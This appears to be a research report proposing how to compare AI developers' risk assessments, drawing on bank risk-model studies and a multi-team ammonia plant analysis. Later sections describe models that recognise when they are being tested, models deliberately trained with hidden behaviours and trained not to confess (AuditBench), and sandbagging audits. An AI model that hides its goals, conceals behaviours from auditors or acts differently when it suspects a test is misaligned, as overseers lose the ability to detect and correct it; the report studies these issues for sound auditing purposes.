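Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested whether banks short of capital report lower risk. They used quarterly data from 15 American and foreign banks between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the participating banks' estimates. They compared these deviations with the bank's Tier 1 capital ratio, which counts only core capital such as shareholders' equity.

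On average, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a probability of default 0.07 percentage points lower for the same loan, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. When Plosser and Santos gave larger loans more weight, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point. They calculate that a gap of this size could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%. They found no such relationship between capital and loss given default.

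Plosser and Santos also looked at changes within each bank, and found that a bank's estimates tended to be lower, relative to its peers', when its capital ratio was lower. A permanently relaxed attitude to risk, which could lead some bankers both to hold less capital and to make lower estimates, cannot explain that. Reverse causation is also unlikely, since reporting lower risk raises a bank's capital ratio.

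The pattern was strongest where a low estimate saves the most capital, for example on loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio. It was weaker for public companies, where more published information leaves banks less discretion. Among the eight banks with enough data, those with less capital also set interest rates that were less closely related to their reported probabilities of default. This result rests on few banks, but it suggests that banks used information to set rates that they left out of their reported estimates. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same main conclusion.

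The two studies seem to conflict on the probability of default, because Firestone and Rezende found that most banks did not deviate systematically.

| | Firestone and Rezende | Plosser and Santos |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 9 | 15 |
| Period | May 2011 | 2010–2013, quarterly |
| Estimates of the probability of default | 1,795 | About 152,000 |
| Loans to public companies | 96% | About 30% |
| Range of significant bank deviations, probability of default | −0.62 to +0.45 percentage points | −0.32 to +0.47 percentage points |
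| Range of significant bank deviations, loss given default | −12.8 to +17.4 percentage points | −5.3 to +4.6 percentage points |

The deviations in the probability of default are similar in size. Plosser and Santos had about 85 times as many estimates, so they could detect differences that a smaller sample would leave uncertain. They also had many more loans to private companies, where the link with capital was stronger. Firestone and Rezende did not test for that link, so their results do not contradict it.

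The ranges are not exactly comparable, however. In the second study, often only two banks had reported on a loan. The median is then halfway between their figures, so each bank's deviation from it is only half the gap between them.

Neither study shows which banks were right, because both compare banks' estimates with those of other banks rather than with actual defaults. Plosser and Santos cite a 2014 study of Germany by Behn and colleagues that used actual defaults. Banks there reported lower probabilities of default for loans whose capital requirement depended on the banks' internal models than for loans under the standard rules, yet the loans under internal models defaulted more often. This is stronger evidence that the estimates were too low, at least in Germany.

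A bank's general tendency toward caution or leniency may still account for only a small part of the disagreement. Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, compared 40 German banks' estimates for 17,000 companies. Estimates for the same company varied widely, but differences in how cautious the banks were on average explained only 5% of the variation, so correcting for them would have left most of the disagreement. Lenders can also disagree about a loan's risk for reasons such as different credit models, incentives or private information. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues find in *Banking on Disagreement* that borrowers pay higher interest rates on loans where this kind of disagreement is greater.

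### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Chemical accidents are closer to catastrophic AI risk in that analysts have to imagine how a disaster might unfold and then estimate each step. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a regulator analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks.

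The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions. Each team first used its own methods to look for possible accidents. They selected rather different scenarios, but all identified the most important hazards. The teams then agreed on 11 reference accidents, such as the rupture of a particular pipe, and six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh used a method without numerical probabilities.

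The highest and lowest estimated frequencies for the same accident differed by a factor of 12 to about 25,000, partly because the teams had made different assumptions about the plant. To estimate how often a pipe breaks, an analyst typically multiplies a failure rate per metre by the length of the pipe and the fraction of the year it is in use. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres for the pipeline that feeds the plant, a difference that alone could change the result a hundredfold.

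The coordinators therefore asked the teams to repeat the calculations with the same assumptions, including pipe lengths, hours of use and the number of deliveries per year. The table shows seven of the 11 accidents.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | The same, with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
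| Rupture of a 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Failure of the arm for unloading ships | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the arm for unloading trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For pipes, the common assumptions mostly worked. The feeding pipeline was now 10 metres long and in use for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. With a failure rate of one in ten million per metre per year, it should break about once in 1.1 million years, and three teams got practically that figure. A fourth took a failure rate from different data and got a frequency five times lower. The highest estimate, about five times the common figure, came from a team that had included external damage as a cause in its original analysis.

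Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. Their figures also show exceptions for the ship unloading arm, where estimates still differed more than 600-fold, and for the truck's tank, where estimates moved further apart because one team's rose about 600-fold between the rounds.

The truck unloading arm shows how a more detailed analysis can increase disagreement. One team split the accident into four possible causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving unexpectedly, a defective flange and a faulty connection. General failure data existed only for mechanical breaks, so the team had to guess how often the other three would occur. Those guesses dominated its result of about one accident in 480 years. The other teams' estimates ranged from one in 170,000 years to one in nearly 7 million. Lauridsen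 and colleagues call the 480-year estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may well be too high, but the team was considering causes for which nobody had good data, so the estimate isn't wrong just because it is far from the others.

### How the teams ranked the accidents

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most likely. With the common assumptions, all six ranked the failure of the ship unloading arm first, although their estimates of its frequency ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. They agreed less in the first round, when two teams ranked the rupture of the 10-inch pipe last or second to last and another ranked it first.

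The seventh team's ranking was nearly the reverse of the other teams'. The team counted how many independent failures would have to occur before an accident could happen, and treated accidents that required more failures as less likely. This method put the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the failure of the ship unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the method, which counts failures without considering how often each one occurs.

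### Different consequences, similar verdicts

The teams also disagreed about how far a dangerous cloud of ammonia would spread. For the rupture of a ship's tank in unfavourable weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The main difficulty was scientific uncertainty about how much liquid ammonia evaporates, rather than dissolves, when it spills on water. The teams' estimates of that share ranged from 8% to 60%.

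For the large refrigerated tank, the main problem was the wording. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the entire contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the surrounding concrete wall held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk. They also found that teams interpreted terms such as "likely event" differently, and AI developers could easily do the same with "severe harm".

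How much these differences matter depends on the decision. Under the Dutch rules of the time, the annual risk of death for someone living near a new plant could not exceed one in a million. Five teams produced comparable estimates of the distance at which the risk falls to that level, and the average distance ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. This twofold difference matters to anyone planning houses, but it is much smaller than the differences in the estimated frequencies of individual accidents. At a risk of one in 100,000, the distances differed tenfold, from 125 to 1,310 metres.

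The teams could also reach the same verdict despite very different estimates. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the Dutch limit was 10 people affected. The six teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000, so all six judged the plant to be over the limit. The coordinators had assumed a dense population nearby to bring out differences between the teams. With one twentieth as many people, some teams would probably have approved the plant and others rejected it.

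Asking each team how uncertain it is would not reveal the full extent of such disagreement. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Amendola described in 1986. Each team gave an error range for its results, and these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates.

### What carries over to AI

A developer's capability threshold depends on the level of danger, so two developers can rank models identically and still disagree about which ones cross their thresholds. For example, given the same ranking of five open-weight models, one developer might place all five below its threshold while the other places the top three above its own. Comparing only the rankings would miss this disagreement, which determines which safeguards each company applies.

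Developers may not even agree on the ranking if their methods differ in kind, as the seventh ASSURANCE team's did. One company might count the layers of safeguards an attacker has to defeat, and another might estimate how easy each layer is to defeat. They could then disagree about which of two protected systems is more dangerous, even with identical test results.

Banks have an advantage over AI developers in checking their risk estimates, because borrowers sometimes default. Global Credit Data (2026) uses records from more than 50 banks since 2007 to track defaults by financial institutions. Defaults were rare but peaked briefly during the global financial crisis and in 2022, when there were defaults related to Russia. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), an EBA staff paper, describes how to find banks' persistent errors using data collected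 between 2017 and 2024. The usual test treats defaults as independent, so the paper corrects for their tendency to cluster among borrowers and over time. With enough data, such tests can show whether the cautious bank or the lenient one estimated risk more accurately.

There are no comparable records of catastrophes caused with AI. If two developers defined the level of danger in the same way but reached different verdicts on the same model, outsiders would know that at least one was wrong, but not which one. Developers can measure some steps toward a disaster, such as whether a model helps a novice correct a failed laboratory procedure. For others, such as how many people would attempt an attack, they have to guess, much like the team that had to guess how often a truck would drive off while still connected.

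## Choosing the reference AI systems

A banking supervisor can invent a portfolio and expect every bank to be able to model it, but a common reference model usually has to be a working AI system. A poor choice of system can make the exercise uninformative. For example, every developer will give a very weak system a low rating, and developers may be unable to run their usual tests on a system that only its owner hosts.

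### What makes a system informative

Every developer must be able to run the system with its own tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, could not freely do this in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. Participants would have to check that the licence allows this kind of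 testing.

The exact version also has to stay available, because a company may want to repeat a test and new participants may join a year later. Nobody can alter or withdraw open weights that others have already downloaded, a benefit listed in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But two testers can still run the same weights differently. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran this Chinese open-weight model at reduced numerical precision, because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for mathematics tests, and without that prompt the scores were 5–10% lower.

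Developers' verdicts are most likely to differ on systems close to their thresholds. Suppose danger could be measured from 0 to 100, and developer A's threshold is 60 while developer B's is 75. Each developer's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probability that a developer with threshold t rates a system of true danger x as "high" is N((x − t) / 10), where N is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

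| True danger of the system | A rates it high | B rates it high |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 55 | 31% | 2% |
| 68 | 79% | 24% |
| 95 | Almost always | 98% |

The systems at 30 and 95 reveal almost nothing about the difference between A and B, while the one at 68 will often distinguish them.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows that a carefully chosen set of models can still be too weak for calibration. The lab selected 18 models that varied in size, accessibility, version and reasoning ability. None crossed even the lab's early-warning line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The set was sensible for a survey of the field, but developers comparing their verdicts on those two risks might well have rated every model low. The set would have been more useful for persuasion, where most of the models crossed the early-warning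 line.

The reference systems should span several levels of danger, because organizers will not know in advance where each developer's thresholds lie on a common scale. Including several levels also lets organizers see whether a developer is stricter about every system or only about the most capable ones. In cybersecurity, existing models already cover such a range. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

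Finally, no participant should have built the system, and the system's training should not have included the participants' tests. A company knows far more about its own model than its competitors do, and has a commercial interest in the result of the assessment. If Amazon took part, for instance, its open-weight model Ergo would be a poor reference for Amazon, though the other participants could still use it.

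Contamination by test questions is harder to detect. If a model has seen the answers to a public test, a developer that relies on that test will overestimate the model's ability, while a developer with private tests will not. The difference in their procedures would be real, but the gap between their estimates might be a poor guide to how they would judge uncontaminated models. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Contamination is one plausible explanation for the larger gap on private benchmarks, although these may also measure different abilities.

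CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 61%. New tests largely solve the problem for open-weight models, because weights that a developer downloaded before the questions were written cannot contain the answers.

Four kinds of system could serve as references, and each meets some of these criteria better than others.

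| Kind | Can every developer run it? | Does the version stay available? | How close is it to the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Some months behind the best closed models |
| Closed model shared under agreement | Only with the owner's help | Only if the owner preserves it | As close as the owner's best model |
| Model with a planted property | Yes, if based on open weights | Yes | Depends on the underlying model |
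| Written dossier | There is nothing to run | Yes | As close as its writers choose |

### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows each day after its release, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Other recent candidates include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Large 4.

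The gap in cybersecurity may be wider. The research organization Epoch AI tracks the gap on its page *Open-weight models*, which gives a lag of six to seven months as of 16 October. The leading open-weight model in cybersecurity on that date was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI's July results show that the measured gap also depends on the test.

| Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
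|---|---|---|---|
| May (Epoch AI) | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| July (AISI) | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July (AISI) | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October (Epoch AI) | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December (Raschka) | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| December (Raschka) | General | Ergo | 6 months |

AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that companies had already released, so the gap between open-weight models and the unreleased models that developers are assessing could be larger.

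General ability is a poor guide to whether an open-weight model is near a particular threshold. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 on its general index, two points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. This score does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is also close to Critical. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 exploit-writing tasks that UK AISI and CAISI set, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

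Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, from which the two institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. It is probably well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which involves well-protected targets. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, however, depends on whether a model gives people significant help with high-impact attacks. Kimi K3 is a promising reference model because developers could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

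Less evidence is available for biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker but not that it knows more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. Organizers would probably want to run their own pilot tests of laboratory troubleshooting before choosing a model for its biological risk, much as OpenAI compared several open-weight models in 2025.

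Open-weight models suit some parts of a risk assessment procedure very well. Developers can apply any prompts, tools or further training they like, so the exercise covers their full elicitation effort. They can also inspect the model's internal activity.

However, much of the safeguards assessment doesn't apply to open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can do only while it controls access to a model: update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access, or shut the system down. No provider can do these things for every copy of an open-weight model. A developer also has no reason to assess whether someone could steal weights that anyone can download. A company like Meta, whose overall verdict takes mitigations into account, would leave out more of its usual procedure than a company that rates capability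 alone.

Refusal training remains, but users can remove it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that were not presented as malicious. One developer might assume that the refusals reduce risk somewhat, while another might assume that any serious attacker would remove the refusal training. Comparing their reasons would be useful in itself.

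### Closed models shared under agreement

Closed models can fill much of this gap, since their owners can share them with filters and monitoring in place. They also include the most capable systems. An owner could provide one version with these safeguards and one without, so that other developers could judge both the model's ability and the safeguards.

Government testers already get something close to this access. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, though the models' own refusal training remained. For its safeguard tests, it used closed models in their public configuration. Giving a competitor similar access for a full risk assessment would be a much bigger step than the exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

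If other developers can access the model only through the owner's servers, they cannot retrain it freely or examine its internal activity, so part of their elicitation and alignment work goes untested. They would also have to rely on the owner's account of how well it monitors users and protects the weights. The owner's assessment is not directly comparable with the others, because the owner may have years of experience with related models. Organizers could still collect it, but should report it separately.

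Closed models may also be needed to compare how developers handle test awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In an alignment assessment, a developer looks for signs that a model would deceive people or work against their instructions. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

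A model's reasoning can raise the possibility that it is being tested without this changing how it acts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

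Without an agreed estimate, two developers could see the same good behaviour and discount it by very different amounts for the possibility that the model suspected a test. A reference model that seldom suspects a test would not reveal that disagreement, because neither developer would have much to discount. Organizers should therefore measure how often each candidate suspects a test and include at least one model that does so often. This could be an open-weight model if it suspects tests often enough.

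### Models with a planted property

If someone has deliberately trained a property into a model, organizers know the right answer and can tell which developers found it. Anthropic used this approach in 2025, when it had teams audit a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some copies learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods.

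An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
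| Chat plus many raw-text prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many prefilled openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus changes to internal activity meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool still missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that learned from documents. The improvement was modest for models that learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared if those models also received the stronger training against confession. A developer's success rate on planted behaviours therefore doesn't estimate how often it would find a problem that arose naturally.

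The tools also helped the investigator identify different behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on the models that defer too much to users, compared with 17 with chat alone. On the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 60 with chat alone. Two developers could have the same overall success rate and still miss different problems, so organizers should report the results for each behaviour.

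A comparison of developers would need a stricter scoring rule than that of Sheshadri and colleagues, who allowed ten guesses and did not penalize wrong ones. Under that rule, an assessor that suspects everything can do well. Organizers could include models without a planted behaviour and count false alarms as well as successes.

They would also need a fair number of models. If two developers have success rates p₁ and p₂ on n models each, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

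√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

For rates of 58% and 35.5%, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points if each developer assesses 14 models, and 9 if each assesses 56. The 22.5-point difference could easily be due to chance with 14 models, but probably not with 56. These figures assume that each result is independent. The comparison could be more precise if both developers assess the same models, and less precise if several of the models behave similarly.

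The existing models are useful for practice, but they and their training data are public, so participants could look up the answers. Organizers would have to plant new behaviours and keep them secret until every developer had submitted its findings.

Planted behaviours mainly test a developer's ability to investigate alignment. They do not show where the developer sets capability thresholds or how it judges filters and monitoring. Organizers can test elicitation in a similar way, by training a model to hide a capability they have already measured. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting this kind of deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging.

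### Written dossiers

A written dossier would describe an imaginary AI system in enough detail for a developer to reach a verdict without running anything. It could contain test results, examples of the model's behaviour, the planned safeguards, and information about who would have access. Each developer would then apply its usual threat models, thresholds and decision process.

Dossiers would let organizers change one fact at a time. For example, a developer could assess a system that scores 55% on virology troubleshooting, and later an otherwise identical system that scores 70%. Another pair could differ only in whether the provider checks users' identities. Real models rarely allow such comparisons because they differ in many ways at once. Organizers could also describe a system that is more capable than any open-weight model and close to the thresholds.

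The description would have to specify the possible attackers, or developers would imagine different ones. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. A dossier could use these to distinguish, for example, a biology student working alone for a month from a funded group with a laboratory and two years to work. But if the aim is to compare the developers' threat models, organizers should leave the attackers out and ask each developer to specify them.

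A dossier does not show whether a developer chooses good tests, runs them properly, or brings out a model's full ability. It also gives the developer all the relevant evidence, whereas in practice much of the work is deciding what to look for. The choice of evidence could also favour some participants. OpenAI would find a dossier full of its own troubleshooting tests easy to interpret, while a company that relies on trials with human participants might consider it inadequate. People may also judge an imaginary system more strictly than one their company wants to release, since a strict verdict on an imaginary system has no consequences for them.

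### A sample set

The following set illustrates how the four kinds could complement each other. It is not an existing proposal, and the choice of models would soon be out of date.

| System | Purpose |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | A less capable model with published government tests, against which developers can check their own measurements |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The open-weight model closest to the frontier in general ability, and so a good candidate for splitting developers' verdicts |
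| A copy of GLM-5.2 with a secret planted behaviour | A test of alignment auditing with a known answer |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, shared by Anthropic under agreement | A test of how developers treat a highly test-aware model and judge a provider's monitoring and access controls |
| A dossier on an imaginary, more capable system | A comparison of judgment when every developer has the same evidence |

The original GLM-5.2 could also serve as a control for the copy with the planted behaviour. But developers could compare the two sets of weights and guess that the altered copy has the planted behaviour. To prevent this, organizers could supply another copy with harmless extra training and not reveal which was which. One model with a planted behaviour would be enough to try out the method but not to rank the developers' auditing skills.

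In later rounds, organizers could keep GLM-5.2 but replace Kimi K3.1 Pro as better open-weight models appear. Since GLM-5.2 itself would not change, a change in a developer's verdict on it would mean that the developer's procedure or its view of the outside world had changed.

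## Fixing the test case and what each developer reports

Two developers that download the same weights may still be assessing different risks. A model with a command line can do things that the same model cannot in a chat window, and a service open to anyone attracts different users from one restricted to verified security teams. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, therefore lists tools, computing power, release strategy, human oversight and the number of users as sources of risk, alongside the model's capabilities.

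To turn a model into a reference case, organizers have to specify these circumstances in writing. But they have to let developers decide which tests to run and which attackers to expect. Otherwise every participant would follow the organizers' procedure, and nobody would learn much about the developers' own.

### What the organizers fix

The table describes a reference case for cybersecurity, invented for illustration.

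| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights and how to run them | One open-weight model at its published numerical precision, with specified software and settings |
| Tools | A command line and web search |
| Computing power | Up to $1,000 of use per customer per day |
| Safeguards | The model's refusal training and a filter supplied by the organizers |
| Access | Anyone with a payment card, through a hosted service |
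| Time horizon | The 12 months from 1 January 2027 |
| Harm | Cyberattacks that each cause at least $100 million in damage |

Instructions for running the weights need to be detailed. Moonshot AI found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' services running its open-weight Kimi models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores that users reported came from wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. Willison adds that knowing a host's numerical precision may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform, and that tool use is especially fragile. vLLM is a program for running models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users of Kimi K2 to choose copies with an updated chat template, the file that converts messages and tool descriptions into the text a model reads. Organizers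 should therefore distribute the template, settings and software with the weights.

For a closed model, they also have to name the exact version. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

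Computing power matters because attackers with more of it can try more times. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give a 99% chance. Organizers should fix how much computing a customer can buy. Developers should report how much computing they use in their own tests, but they should not have to keep to a common limit, because that amount is part of their procedure.

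The hosted service in the example is imaginary. In reality anyone could download the weights and avoid the filter, so developers would have to assume that only the hosted version exists. This makes the case less realistic, but it lets organizers compare how developers judge filters and access rules. Organizers could also ask for a second verdict on the weights as released.

### What each developer decides

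Developers still choose their own tests, elicitation, threat model and capability threshold. The threat model is the hardest of these to separate from what the organizers fix. The organizers specify who can use the service, but each developer decides which of those people would attempt an attack, how they would do it and what would stop them.

Companies assume very different attackers. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' frameworks. The AI company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while Nvidia's framework did not describe any attackers. Zhang warns that two companies can seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

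A shared vocabulary would expose such differences without forcing developers to agree. Each could choose its own attacker but describe it using Zhang's tiers, for example as someone with a budget of $50,000 to $1 million and one to six months to work. In a second round, organizers could prescribe one attacker for everyone, as the coordinators of the ammonia exercise prescribed common pipe lengths, and see how much the disagreement shrinks.

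Developers should also state their baseline, the situation they compare the model's effect with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies use human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or competitors' models. The choice can change the assessment's conclusion, as in Google DeepMind's comparisons with rivals' public models.

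### A submission in eight stages

Each developer would submit its assessment in eight parts and lock each part before starting the next. Otherwise, people who already knew their verdict might adjust their earlier answers to fit it.

| Stage | What the developer submits | What a new difference at this stage points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check | Results on a few simple tasks from the organizers | A faulty setup |
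| 2. Risks considered | Every risk it would assess for this system | The scope of the assessment |
| 3. Raw scores | Results of its chosen tests with the supplied settings | The choice of tests and scoring |
| 4. Best elicited ability | Results after its own prompts, tools and training | Elicitation |
| 5. Likelihood or uplift | How much the system raises the chance of the specified harm | The threat model and baseline |
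| 6. Threshold verdict | Whether the system reaches its own threshold | Where the threshold lies |
| 7. Safeguards required | Protections it would demand before release | How much remaining risk it accepts |
| 8. Confidence and reasons | How sure it is, and what would change its mind | How it treats uncertainty |

The identity check serves the same purpose as the banks' initial comparison of prices, but a few trivial questions may not be enough. Moonshot's verification checks the settings first and then runs several tests, including mathematics problems with very long answers, which catch errors that short tests miss. Moonshot reports that the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. That should add little to the cost of a full risk assessment.

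Organizers should collect each developer's list of risks before revealing which harm the later stages concern. Otherwise, every developer will include that harm. Differences in scope can make assessments diverge considerably. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes they assessed accounted for 38% of the divergence.

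Developers need to report more than a test's name, because the same test can be run in different ways. OpenAI, for example, once made a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols harder by converting it into open-ended questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case and proposes a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts, that organizers could adapt. Under the standard, a developer reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human or other comparison. It also reports which results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove its conclusions wrong, and any notable disagreements about interpreting the results.

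McCaslin and colleagues wrote the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Organizers would need to add entries for the likelihood of harm and the safeguards required. They would also need to remember that a developer can fully meet the standard even if its test is weak.

### Two developers with the same scores

Suppose developers A and B assess the invented case. Both pass the identity check and list cyberattacks among the risks. Both happen to use the same simulated company network. Like AISI's simulations, it has no active defenders and gives the model initial access. For both developers, the model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with the supplied settings and in 6 of 10 after the developer's own elicitation.

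Their assessments diverge at stage 5. Each expects the model to enable 50 groups to make a serious attempt that they would not otherwise have made. A thinks that 20% of these groups would get into a suitable target, and that 1% of those would get past the defenders and cause $100 million in damage. B's figures are 40% and 5%. The expected number of additional severe attacks, μ, is therefore:

A: μ = 50 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.1

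B: μ = 50 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 1

If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is approximately 1 − e^(−μ), or 10% for A and 63% for B. Suppose also that A's policy requires stronger protections once this chance reaches 25%, and B's once it reaches 5%.

| | With A's threshold (25%) | With B's threshold (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate (10%) | Not reached | Reached |
| B's estimate (63%) | Reached | Reached |

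A concludes that the model has not reached A's threshold, and B concludes that it has reached B's. A would change its verdict if it adopted either B's estimate or B's threshold, but B would change its verdict only if it adopted both of A's figures.

At stage 7, A accepts the service as described, while B would admit only verified security professionals. At stage 8, A writes that it would reconsider if the model completed an attack on a network with active defenders. B writes that it would lower its estimate if the model repeatedly failed to. Both developers have named the same experiment, which the organizers could run.

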